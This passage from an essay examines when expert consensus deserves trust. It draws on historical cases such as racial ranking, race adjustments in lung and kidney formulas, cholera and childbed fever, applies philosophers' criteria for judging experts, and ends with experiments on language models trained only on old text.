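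Psychologists took up that question with tests the US Army had given recruits in the First World War. In 1923 Carl Brigham used the scores to rank European nationalities, and supporters of immigration limits cited him. He withdrew the study in 1930 as "without foundation", partly because the tests depended on language and familiarity with American life. Otto Klineberg then studied Black children whose families had moved from the South to New York. By 1935 he had found that the longer the children had lived in the city, the higher they scored. He also checked southern school records and found no sign that brighter children had been more likely to move. Better schools were the obvious explanation, though he could not rule out others from his data.

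### The UNESCO statements of 1950 and 1951

After the Second World War, UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, asked eight scholars, most of them social scientists, for a statement on race. The American sociologist E. Franklin Frazier, who was Black, chaired the meeting, and the anthropologist Ashley Montagu did most of the drafting. Their statement of July 1950 said there was no proof that human groups differed in inborn mental characteristics. It called race less a biological phenomenon than a "social myth", and added that biology supported universal brotherhood because people are born with a drive to cooperate.

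Many geneticists and physical anthropologists objected to the first statement. They thought it confused race as a description of inherited physical variation with the myths people told about race, and some saw no evidence for an inborn drive to cooperate. They also complained that a lack of proof of differences is not proof of equality. UNESCO therefore asked twelve specialists in those subjects to write a second statement. In their 1951 text, they dropped the references to a social myth and a cooperative drive. They wrote that available knowledge gave no reason to believe that groups differed in inborn capacity for intellectual development, but also that some such capacities might "possibly" be more common in one group than in another.

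UNESCO circulated this text to other scientists and printed their comments. The British statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher still dissented, believing that human groups differed profoundly in inborn intellectual and emotional capacity. The American geneticist Hermann Muller, a strong opponent of racism, thought it unlikely that groups differing in so many genes would differ in none that affected the mind. A poll of scientists in 1952 would have found wide agreement that nobody had shown any race to be inferior, but less agreement that there were no inborn average differences at all. A minority of psychologists still argue for such differences, but most geneticists and anthropologists consider the evidence poor and racial categories a crude substitute for ancestry.

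### Data, new entrants and politics

Neither new data nor politics alone can explain these changes. Tiedemann published figures against the racial ranking in 1836, and Jarvis refuted the census in 1844, but most people did not change their minds. American scientists also continued to rank the races after the Union's victory in 1865 freed four million people.

People whom the professions had shut out often did the work that changed expert opinion, including Gardener, Lee, Thompson and Hollingworth on sex. On race, Boas and Klineberg were both Jewish and had reason to scrutinize claims about inferior stock. These newcomers tested assumptions that had suited their predecessors, though not all tested the same ones. Lee, for example, said nothing about Pearson's racial views. Firmin's case suggests that a single newcomer achieves little until there are enough colleagues to take up the work.

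The best evidence that politics affected the timing comes from the 1930s. In *The Retreat of Scientific Racism* (1992), the historian Elazar Barkan describes how Boas asked leading anthropologists in 1935 to sign a statement against Nazi race theory, and almost all declined. In December 1938, a month after the attacks on German Jews known as Kristallnacht, 1,284 American scientists signed a manifesto condemning the theory, although the evidence about race had hardly changed since 1935.

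Politics may also have pushed some scientists further than the evidence went, as critics of the 1950 statement complained. But a claim can be correct even if people accept it partly for political reasons, and the arguments against racial ranking were already good when Boas could not find signatures. On women, data and new entrants seem to have mattered more than politics, because Lee and Thompson published well before Britain or the United States gave women the vote nationally. However, neither would have had a laboratory or a degree if campaigners had not opened the universities to women.

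### From Cartwright's spirometer to the lung formulas

Experts had rejected racial ranking by the 1950s, but some clinical formulas that treated Black bodies as a separate kind stayed in use. These formulas contain a race adjustment, a factor that changes a patient's result according to recorded race. The oldest well-known adjustment applies to lung function, and the historian Lundy Braun traced its history in *Breathing Race into the Machine* (2014).

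*Promoting Anti-Racism in Clinical Practice* begins its account with Jefferson, who supposed in the 1780s that Black people had a different "pulmonary apparatus". *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025), drawing on Braun's work, recounts that John Hutchinson invented the spirometer in London in the 1840s and showed that lung capacity rises with height. Cartwright soon used the spirometer to argue that slaves' smaller lung capacity was a racial trait. After the Civil War, the astronomer Benjamin Gould reported lower capacity in Black Union soldiers, and Hoffman used such figures in 1896. Later researchers also found differences and often assumed they were inborn.

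By the late twentieth century, many laboratories had built a correction for race into their spirometer software. According to *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*, older formulas multiplied the expected result by 0.88 for Black patients and 0.94 for Asian patients. If the expected result for a healthy white man was 4.0 litres, it was 3.52 litres for a Black man of the same age and height. If each man breathed out 3.1 litres, the white man would score 78 per cent of his expected value and the Black man 88 per cent. Many doctors treated 80 per cent as the lower limit of normal, so only the white man would seem to have a problem.

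This affected compensation as well as treatment. In 1999 the insulation maker Owens Corning, facing asbestos lawsuits, asked a Baltimore court to require Black workers to show lower lung function scores than white workers before they could sue.

In 2012, a new set of equations replaced the fixed multipliers with separate standards for each group, but still predicted 10 to 15 per cent lower lung function for African Americans. The international team behind those equations published one equation for everybody in 2022, and the American Thoracic Society recommended it in April 2023. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* summarises the reasons: low lung function carries a similar risk of death whatever the patient's race, race-specific equations predict illness and surgical complications no better than race-neutral ones, and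 they can hide emphysema in Black patients.

Average lung function differs between racial groups, and specialists disagree about what to do with the difference. Cooper and Stanojevic (2024), in *Is lung function in a race against time?*, attribute it to the many things people are exposed to over their lives. If they are right, a separate standard for each group treats damage from poor air or poor nutrition as normal. *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic* (2026) answers that nobody fully understands the remaining variation, and that ignoring ancestry might discard information that matters to patients. Both sides accept that people vary more within these groups than between them.

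A single standard can also do harm, because it makes some healthy Black patients look ill. A surgeon might then refuse to remove a tumour, or an employer might reject an applicant for a job that requires a breathing test. Hughes (2024), in *Ethnicity corrections in pulmonary function test reports*, revives an older proposal to note the patient's ethnic origin in the report without changing the numbers. That seems sensible, because doctors could then consider the patient's history without the risk of mistaking a corrected score for an uncorrected one.

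### The kidney multiplier

The kidney adjustment was much newer. Doctors use the level of creatinine, a waste product that comes largely from muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A healthy young adult's result, called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), is around 100 millilitres per minute for a standard body size. In 1999 researchers added a race term because Black participants in their study had more creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. Some attributed this to greater muscle mass, relying on small, poor studies. The term raised a Black patient's result by 21.2 per cent in the 1999 formula and 15.9 per cent in its 2009 successor, according to *Systematic review of international studies evaluating MDRD and CKD-EPI*.

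Under the 2009 formula, laboratories multiplied a Black patient's eGFR by 1.159. American patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant when their eGFR is 20 or lower. If a Black patient and a white patient had the same age, sex and creatinine level, and both had a result of 19 before the race adjustment, the white patient qualified but the Black patient, whose reported result was 22, did not. A Black patient qualified only when the unadjusted result fell to about 17.

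*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and estimated that the typical patient would have reached the threshold 1.9 years sooner without the multiplier. It also found that the race-adjusted figure was too high near the threshold compared with direct measurement. An earlier study of the same cohort had found that removing the multiplier made the estimates less accurate on average over the whole range. Both findings can be true because a formula can be right on average but wrong at the level where doctors make a particular decision.

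In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* reports that the task force compared 26 approaches between September 2020 and June 2021 and heard testimony from patients and specialists. Its criteria included accuracy, the supply of laboratory tests, the diversity of the people behind each equation and the effects on care. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that simply deleting the multiplier would raise diagnosed kidney disease among Black adults from 5.8 to 10.4 per cent, or about 981,000 more people, some of whom would get a diagnosis they didn't need.

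The task force instead recommended a new equation, fitted from the start without race. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* dates its release to September 2021. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* explains that the recommendation rested mainly on a study led by the kidney specialist Lesley Inker. Her team compared each formula with direct measurement.

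| Formula | Typical error, Black patients | Typical error, other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old formula was fairer because it led to the same treatment for Black and other patients with the same measured kidney function. He cites a projection that 5.51 million white and other non-Black adults would lose a diagnosis of kidney disease under the new equation. The table partly supports him, since the errors for the two groups are 3.2 points apart with the old multiplier and 7.5 with the new equation. But the old formula erred in a direction that delayed care for Black patients, who are more than three times as likely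 as white Americans to have kidney failure. It also required somebody to decide who counted as Black, and offered no good way to classify a patient with one Black parent. Measuring cystatin C, another substance in the blood, along with creatinine gives a more accurate estimate without race, so laboratories face this choice between errors partly because they use a cheaper test.

The American transplant system also tried to repair the harm. From January 2023, it required hospitals to search old records for Black patients who would have qualified sooner without the multiplier, and to credit them with the lost waiting time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 people had received credit by June 2025, a median of 1.7 years. Transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy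 began, with no significant change for everyone else. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the time could have contributed. According to AP's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026), 7,484 of those credited had received a kidney, but fewer than one in three Black candidates got any credit. Some candidates were not diagnosed until their kidneys failed, and some hospitals may have lacked the staff to do the search.

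In 2026 doctors were still extending the change. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations urged prescribers to use the 2021 equation for drug doses too, replacing a nearly fifty-year-old formula based on data from 249 white men. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of specialties and institutions moving away from race-based tools. An assistant that deferred to kidney specialists would have applied the multiplier until September 2021 and, if its makers kept it up to date, rejected it afterwards. Some chatbots kept repeating the withdrawn formulas.

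## When agreement among experts is evidence

Agreement among experts supports a claim only if they would be less likely to agree if the claim were false. American kidney specialists used the race multiplier for about two decades and then recommended dropping it, so their agreement was misleading at least once.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. A reader has no idea whether a claim is true, so she gives it a probability of 0.5. If it is true, experts will agree on it with probability 0.95. She learns that they do agree. To update her estimate, she also needs the probability that they would have agreed if the claim were false.

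| Chance of agreement if the claim is true | Chance of agreement if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 0.66 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 0.90 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. If experts would agree on a claim with probability 0.95 when it is true and 0.80 when it is false, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A reader who first gave the claim a probability of 0.50 should now give it 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54, so she has learned almost nothing from their agreement.

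Members of a profession could agree on a claim even if it were false, because they had all learned it from the same teachers or had turned away the people most likely to object. Medical professors in 1855 would very probably have agreed that women were unfit for medicine whether or not it was true. They would have found it much harder to keep agreeing that vaccination worked if it hadn't, because vaccinated children would have kept dying of smallpox.

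In such a profession, a reader learns more from a dispute than from agreement. Experts who have a 0.80 chance of agreeing on a false claim have a 0.20 chance of failing to agree on it, compared with 0.05 for a true claim. A reader who finds them disagreeing should lower her probability that the claim is true from 0.5 to 0.20.

Nobody can look up the chance that experts would have agreed on a falsehood. Philosophers who write about trusting experts have mostly looked for signs that outsiders can use to judge how high that chance is.

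### A hundred experts who count as three

Experts who share a source of error add less than their number suggests. If *n* experts each estimate a quantity, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the average of their estimates is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose there are 100 experts and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. The formula gives 100 ÷ 30.7, so they count for about 3 independent experts. A thousand such experts also count for about 3, because the result can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is about 3.3 here. Four experts whose errors were independent would count for more than the thousand. The formula applies to averages of numbers, such as estimates of a group's mean brain size, but something similar happens with opinions. Anatomists who all relied on Morton's skulls would have shared any fault in his collection,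 however many of them there were.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, worked out how much evidence a second expert's agreement adds. Suppose one expert believes a claim and another then agrees. The likelihood ratio for both opinions together is the first expert's ratio times the chance that the second would agree with the first if the claim were true, divided by the chance that he would agree if it were false. For a guru's blind follower, both chances are 1, so his agreement leaves the ratio unchanged.

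A follower's agreement can add no evidence even if he doesn't follow blindly. Suppose the first expert would accept the claim with probability 0.8 if it were true and 0.4 if it were false (these numbers are invented too). His acceptance raises the reader's probability from 0.5 to 0.67. If a colleague also accepts the claim, but would agree with the first expert 80 per cent of the time whether or not the claim is true, the reader's probability stays at 0.67. Goldman calls such a colleague a non-discriminating reflector. If the colleague instead runs his own test, and agrees 80 per cent of the time when the claim is true but only 40 per cent when it is false, his agreement raises the probability to 0.80. The New Orleans doctors who deferred to Cartwright because of his reputation were closer to reflectors than to colleagues who ran their own tests.

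In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle at least needs qualifying when the reader doesn't know how good the leading expert is. If well-informed people compared several experts and chose to follow this one, their choice is some evidence that he is reliable.

### What an outsider can check

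Goldman lists five things a novice can use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, the opinions of other experts, credentials and other appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past record. Credentials are partly a form of agreement, because established experts grant them to people who have mastered the beliefs those experts consider basic. A degree from an 1850s medical school was therefore weak evidence that those beliefs were true.

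Arguments are more useful, though a novice usually can't judge the technical parts. Goldman suggests watching whether one expert answers the other's objections and the other doesn't. He warns that a quick, polished reply may only show practice in debating.

On interests, he cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports on research funded by non-profit organisations, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those on research funded by drug companies. He thinks a bias shared by a whole field is more serious, because an outsider who asks more people in the field will encounter the same bias.

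Goldman thinks an expert's past record may be the best guide to whether to trust them. His example is a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can check it today, but anyone there can on the day, and an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right has earned trust on the next one. Some claims of the 1850s faced a similar test, since parents could see which children caught smallpox in an epidemic. But claims about the capacity of women whom medical schools shut out never faced such a test, so experts could be wrong for decades without damaging their record.

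Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, turns such signs into a procedure for somebody with a high-school education and access to the web. She ranks sources from laypeople up to leaders of the field, recognisable by their prizes and election to learned societies. She marks down sources who have conflicts of interest, misrepresent opponents, or repeat a publicly refuted claim without answering the refutation. She advises laypeople to suspend judgment until the vast majority of diverse, trustworthy experts agree, and then to accept their view and not worry about a handful of dissenters.

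Anderson tests the procedure on climate change. In one survey she cites, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes found that 75 per cent of papers endorsed human-caused warming or took it for granted, 25 per cent took no position, and none rejected it. The procedure works well there because anyone can find the survey and notice that the dissenters mostly avoid scientific journals.

Her method would have worked less well in 1855. Agassiz and Morton would have ranked at the top. Her tests of honesty would have flagged Nott, who advertised the political uses of his science, but not an honest professor who had never taught a woman and believed what his own professors had told him.

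### What else could explain a consensus

Goldman and Anderson both give weight to experts' independence, but experts can reach the same wrong answer without copying each other. Tucker (2003), in *The epistemic significance of consensus*, argues that a consensus needs an explanation and that shared knowledge is only one possible explanation. He would infer knowledge if nobody coerced the experts, there were many of them, and no subgroup shared an interest or bias that could explain its agreement. Soviet biologists' endorsement of Trofim Lysenko's theory of heredity fails the first condition because dissenters risked the Gulag.

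Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), objects that different biases can push people towards the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. An eminent scientist had apparently refuted the rival theory that bacteria caused them, and physiologists thought bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies earned more from antacids that patients took for years than they would from one course of antibiotics. These largely unrelated causes together kept a false belief in place until 1984, when Barry Marshall swallowed the bacteria to make his case.

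Belief in a ranking of races probably lasted for similar reasons. Slaveholders wanted a justification for slavery. Many British naturalists opposed slavery but took European technology as proof that Europeans were more intelligent, and anatomists with large skull collections wanted those collections to have scientific value. Opponents and defenders of slavery both ranked the races, and a reader might have mistaken their agreement for independent confirmation.

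Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is the best explanation of a consensus.

1. The experts mean the same thing by the claim and use the same standards of evidence.
2. Several different lines of evidence seem to support it, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
3. The experts are socially diverse.

He doesn't require unanimity. If each of a hundred people is 95 per cent likely to believe something, all hundred will believe it less than 1 per cent of the time, though more than ninety nearly always will.

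Miller shows why diversity is a separate condition by imagining that every kind of study finds passive smoking harmless, but that tobacco companies turn out to have helped pay for all of them. The evidence looks as varied and consistent as before, but the funding is now another possible explanation for it. He also cites a 1956 consensus report on radiation in which leading American geneticists hid major disagreements about safe doses, partly because they feared losing the subject to physicists.

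The philosopher Helen Longino puts more weight on criticism. In a passage Miller quotes, she writes that a consensus must come from critical dialogue "in which all relevant perspectives are represented". She considers the absence of women and ethnic minorities a serious flaw, even if unintended, because the community loses critics.

Oreskes agrees with much of this in *Why Trust Science?* (2019), which includes Clarke's theory that study damaged women's health among its cases of science going wrong. She thinks a claim is very unlikely to become a consensus unless it has survived rigorous criticism. Clarke's theory fits her argument, since Avery and Jacobi attacked it within a few years and mixed colleges went on teaching women. It is less useful as a test of her argument, because medical professors never generally agreed on it as they had on the older claims about women's intellect. Those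 older claims became a consensus without surviving much criticism, probably because the critics were outside the profession.

### Claims that will last

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that readers ignore the technical evidence and look only at the scientific community. If that community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call a claim a scientific fact, he expects the claim to last as long as science does. He says no claim meeting these criteria has ever been overturned.

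If that is true, such agreement has a very large likelihood ratio. But the record depends on what counts as "diverse". Vickers rejects nineteenth-century physics as a counterexample in his book because about 99 per cent of physicists were men. By that standard, no consensus from before women entered universities in large numbers can count against him, which removes most of the history of science from the test. Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, points out an odd consequence, which is that scientists might have had no agreed facts before then.

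Mößner also objects that a range of perspectives is what matters, and that a person's sex or ethnic background suggests a different perspective but doesn't guarantee one. Alice Lee, for example, did not dispute Karl Pearson's views on race.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, Vickers replies to Mößner and two other reviewers that they all seem to accept the modest idea that some scientific claims are established facts. That seems right. His criteria are meant to pick out only the safest claims, so some true claims won't meet them. An assistant could rely on a claim that meets his criteria, but almost no claim would have met them in 1855.

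### Smallpox, cholera and childbed fever

The experts' record in the 1850s extends beyond race and sex. Lives also depended on whom people believed about three medical questions of the decade.

Edward Jenner, a Gloucestershire doctor, announced in 1798 that infecting people with cowpox, a mild disease caught from cattle, protected them against smallpox. Doctors already inoculated people with smallpox to give them a mild case, so they tested his claim by inoculating vaccinated people in the same way and watching whether they fell ill. Within a few years, doctors in several countries had repeated the test thousands of times. In Sweden, which kept national records of deaths and made vaccination compulsory in 1816, smallpox deaths fell by about nine-tenths.

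Some of these doctors had earned good fees from the older inoculation and stood to lose them if vaccination worked. The profession also corrected itself in public. Jenner had thought protection lasted for life, but vaccinated adults began to catch smallpox, and by the 1830s several German states were revaccinating their soldiers.

Most British medical authorities blamed cholera on bad air from rotting filth, and they had reasons to. The disease killed the most people in the dirtiest districts, and in 1852 the government statistician William Farr showed that London's cholera death rates fell steadily as the ground rose away from the Thames, where the air should have been foulest. But people on low ground also tended to drink the dirtiest water, so Farr's figures couldn't separate the two explanations.

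John Snow, a London doctor, had argued since 1849 that people caught cholera by swallowing a poison in water. In 1854 he found a way to test this in south London, where two companies supplied water to the same streets, often to neighbouring houses. The Lambeth company had recently moved its intake upriver, above the city's sewage, while the Southwark and Vauxhall company still drew from the Thames in London. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people for every 10,000 houses supplied by Southwark and Vauxhall, and 37 for every 10,000 supplied by Lambeth. Neighbours breathed the same air, so bad air could not explain the difference.

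Snow published these figures in 1855. That year a scientific committee of the General Board of Health considered his theory and saw no reason to adopt it. Still, agreement about bad air was never as firm as official reports made it look. In 1853 *The Lancet* had admitted, "We know nothing; we are at sea in a whirlpool of conjecture."

Childbed fever, an infection of the womb after birth, killed many mothers, and the deaths often came in clusters. In 1795 Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen listed 77 patients and who had attended each birth, and admitted that he had carried the disease to some of them. A Manchester surgeon later reported on a midwife who attended thirty women for a charity in one month from December 1830. Sixteen of them caught the fever and died. The charity's other midwives delivered 380 women in the same month, none of whom caught it. If every woman had run the same risk, the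 odds against all sixteen cases being among one midwife's patients would have been far more than a billion to one.

In *The Contagiousness of Puerperal Fever* (1843), the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes collected reports of clusters of the disease and concluded that doctors and nurses carried it from patient to patient. Charles Meigs, a leading Philadelphia professor who taught that the ovaries governed women's minds, rejected this conclusion. In 1854 he wrote that he preferred to attribute a run of deaths in one man's practice to "accident, or Providence". Hugh Hodge, another leading Philadelphia professor, also denied that doctors carried the fever. Holmes reprinted his essay in 1855 with a reply to both men.

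Many British doctors already agreed with Holmes. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis began making medical students in Vienna wash their hands in chlorinated lime. The share of mothers who died on his ward fell from about 11 per cent in 1846 to about 1 per cent in 1848, and accounts of this were in print by 1849.

A reader needed only arithmetic, not anatomy, to follow the Manchester report. Meigs would have passed Anderson's test of whether an expert answers his critics, because "it was chance" has the form of an answer, so a reader had to ask how likely such a coincidence was. She might also have noticed that any doctor who accepted Holmes's conclusion had to consider whether he had killed his own patients.

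### Six claims and five rules

Comparing the philosophers' accounts requires restating each one as a rule that somebody could have applied in 1855. These one-line versions leave out some of what the philosophers meant.

- Majority: accept whatever most credentialed experts on the question believe.
- Goldman: accept what most experts believe if many of them reached it by separate routes and their field has no shared stake in it.
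- Anderson: accept what the vast majority of trustworthy experts believe, and otherwise suspend judgment.
- Miller: accept a consensus that meets his three conditions.
- Vickers: accept what 95 per cent of a large, international and diverse community would call a fact.

Longino's account would give much the same results as Miller's. None of these rules calls for rejecting a claim, so an assistant that follows them can go wrong on a true claim only by not stating it as fact.

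| Claim | View today | Majority | Goldman | Anderson | Miller | Vickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The races rank in intellect by brain size | Rejected | Wrongly accepts | Withholds | Unclear | Withholds | Withholds |
| The races had separate origins | Rejected | Depends on whom one counts | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| Women are unfit for medical study | Rejected | Wrongly accepts | Withholds | Wrongly accepts | Withholds | Withholds |
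| Vaccination protects against smallpox | Upheld | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Wrongly withholds if diversity must include women | Wrongly withholds if diversity must include women |
| Bad air causes cholera | Rejected | Wrongly accepts | May wrongly accept | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |
| Doctors do not carry childbed fever | Rejected | Depends on the country | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds | Withholds |

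Several of these entries are debatable. Tiedemann, Prichard and Humboldt's dissent from the brain ranking could prove that experts had reached no consensus, or the three could be among the few dissenters Anderson tells laypeople to disregard. Miller's rule gives a firmer reason to withhold the claim, because nobody had accounted for the small skulls of Morton's Peruvians.

Anderson's rule does worst on claims about women. She asks for diversity mainly in experts' fields, methods and types of evidence, and professors who disagreed about much else agreed that women were unfit. Elsewhere in the paper she says that laypeople's own knowledge bears on some scientific questions and that they may criticise a theory for the values built into it. Sojourner Truth used her own knowledge and criticised such values at Akron. A reader who followed the whole paper would therefore have been somewhat better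 protected from the professors' error than one who followed only the one-line rule.

Cholera is the hardest case for Goldman's rule that agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Physicians blamed the air because infected districts smelled, and a statistician blamed it after comparing districts' heights above the river. Few of them had much to gain from that conclusion. They were wrong because foul air and contaminated water usually occurred together. Including women or the poor among the experts might not have exposed the mistake, but Snow exposed it by comparing neighbouring houses with different water suppliers.

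The two rules that require diversity would keep a reader in 1855 from deferring to experts on race and sex, but read strictly, they would also keep the reader from deferring on vaccination. Miller wants diversity because it guards against influences one can expect, such as men's views of women, and also against influences nobody has thought of. The male doctors of 1855 were not obviously biased about cowpox, so a reader who guards only against expected influences can accept their agreement on vaccination, but a reader who must also guard against unknown ones cannot.

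A narrower condition, that the experts include the people the claim is about, works better in these cases. Doctors could catch smallpox, and they vaccinated their own children. Women and Black people were nearly absent from the institutions that judged their intellects, and mothers had no say in the debate over whether doctors were infecting them. But this condition would not have given people a reason to doubt the experts on cholera, and it is easy to think of once we know which claims were right.

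The six cases were hand-picked, so they can illustrate how the rules work but cannot measure how reliable the rules are. Five of the six claims are false, so an assistant that withheld everything doctors said would get five out of six, better than the majority rule and possibly better than Anderson's. Even six random cases would be too few, because a rule that is right 70 per cent of the time would get them all right about one time in eight. Measuring reliability would require a large random sample of what experts taught in the 1850s, including the thousands of dull, correct claims that nobody remembers.

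### Whether laypeople should dissent

Teaching people to look for flaws in expert agreement may do more harm than good. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that when experts disagree, laypeople can't reliably reach a better justified judgment. Because laypeople lack the training to settle the question directly, Goldman and his successors tell them to judge the experts instead, but the paper argues that this is probably unreliable too.

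Stories about lone geniuses also make dissent look more successful than it is. Slate Star Codex's *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* checks the first ten names on a popular list of ridiculed scientists who turned out to be right, and finds the list not very convincing. One is Svante Arrhenius, who barely got his degree in 1884 for a theory that dissolved salts split into charged particles, and won a Nobel Prize for it in 1903. If most such stories are like his, a layperson loses little by waiting for the experts to change their minds, although women refused by medical schools in 1855 would have had to wait about half a century.

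The signs that should have made readers doubt the science of race could also have made them doubt vaccination. Public vaccinators in England earned a fee for each patient, so an opponent in 1855 could truthfully say they had a financial interest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experts agree on 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 false, and that a sign such as a shared financial interest accompanies 60 per cent of the false claims and 10 per cent of the true ones. The sign would then accompany 30 false claims and 95 true ones. A claim with the sign would have a 24 per cent chance of being false, compared with 5 per cent for claims overall, but anyone who rejected every such claim would still be wrong about three times in four.

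This is a good reason not to treat a warning sign as a refutation, but a weaker reason to ignore it, because a reader who notices one can check the evidence before deciding. She would have found that the case for vaccination rested on inoculation tests and Swedish death records, while the claim that women were unfit for medicine rested on general impressions and the fact that no woman had matched Newton.

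Laypeople can also act sensibly without deciding which expert is right. A pregnant woman in Philadelphia in 1855 could not have settled the dispute between Meigs and Holmes, but she could have asked whether her doctor had recently attended anyone with childbed fever. Holmes advised any doctor with two cases close together to stop delivering babies for at least a month. Choosing a different doctor would have been a small inconvenience if Holmes was wrong, and could have saved her life if he was right.

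## Experiments with language models, 2023–2026

People who choose quotations from 1855 to show what an AI assistant would have said then already know which side was right. A model trained on text from that period could answer without this hindsight, but none built so far is a fair substitute for an assistant of 1855. Other researchers have asked ordinary chatbots about race-based medicine, retracted papers and claims that a doctor endorses. Those experiments are better evidence of how real assistants defer, though newer models have replaced nearly all the ones tested.

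### Models trained on old text

TimeCapsuleLLM, also called TimeCapsule, is the model closest in date to the 1850s. Hayk Grigorian created it as a student at Muhlenberg College in Pennsylvania, and Popular Science called it a hobby project. Its download page, haykgrigorian's *TimeCapsuleLLM 1800-1875 London*, lists versions with 200 million to 1.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *TimeCapsule* (Grigorian and Yaghoobian, 2026) describes the largest version, which was trained on a collection of British publications and some American ones. Parliamentary and legal documents make up 37 per cent of the collection, medical ones 7.4 per cent and scientific ones 1.6 per cent.

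The other three models learned from twentieth-century text as well. *History LLMs*, by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, introduces Ranke-4B, a family of models from the University of Zurich. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on Polish models, gives Ranke-4B's size and dates. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues built TypewriterLM and describe it in *A Language Model from 1913* (2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie-1930, the largest such model they knew of, in *Introducing talkie* (2026). The table measures text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

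| Model | Training text | Cutoff | Parameters | Tuning for conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsule | About 13 billion tokens, mostly British | 1875 | 1.2 billion | None reported |
| Ranke-4B | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | Texts from before the cutoff |
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, nearly all from Harvard's library | 1913 | 7.24 billion | Answers assembled from pre-1913 passages |
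| talkie-1930 | 260 billion tokens of English | 1930 | 13 billion | Old reference books, then feedback from present-day models |

These projects offer little direct evidence on race or sex. Grigorian and Yaghoobian mapped fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire by how closely TimeCapsule associates them. "Progress" fell near "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary", whereas in a modern model it fell near "improvement" and "machine". That fits what historians know of the period, but a two-dimensional map can distort the distances between terms, and a model may link two words because writers disagreed about them.

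A weak model's output is easy to overinterpret. When the researchers prompted TimeCapsule with the word "computer", it produced a passage about a right lung "enlarged and hypertrophied". They explained this as a chain of Victorian associations from calculation to death statistics to diseased lungs. A simpler explanation is that a small model drifted into the language of its ten thousand medical documents. Someone who asked it about women's intellect could just as easily read a Victorian theory into a random sentence.

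Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, tested talkie's moral opinions indirectly. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict how that model would complete sentences about contested subjects. One sentence concerned a married woman taking a paid job when her husband could support the household. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. The average fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked with talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked with GPT-5.5.

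So talkie's opinions lowered people's view of the past, and because assignment was random, the choice of model probably caused this. But the two models also differ in style and ability. The researchers also selected completions that were coherent and possible to guess, which may have sharpened the contrast. They warn that talking with such a model can't establish what people of the time believed.

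### Why none of them can run the 1855 test

These models' training cutoffs are too late to isolate the views of the 1850s. Text up to 1875 could include Darwin's ranking of the sexes from 1871 and Clarke's theory of limited energy from 1873. Text up to 1930 could also include Boas on immigrants' heads and Hollingworth on menstruation. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model with an earlier cutoff, judging by its name, but the model works in classical Chinese. The same paper discounts MonadGPT (2023) because it is only a modern model given further training on old text.

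A model with a cutoff of 1930 does not consistently answer as if it were 1930. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a post on Res Obscura, the historian Benjamin Breen reports asking talkie a hundred times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860. One answer described Buchanan as president and Lincoln as his expected successor. An answer that sounds like 1860 may still draw on books from the next seventy years, so talkie may be less suitable for a test set in 1855 than these results suggest.

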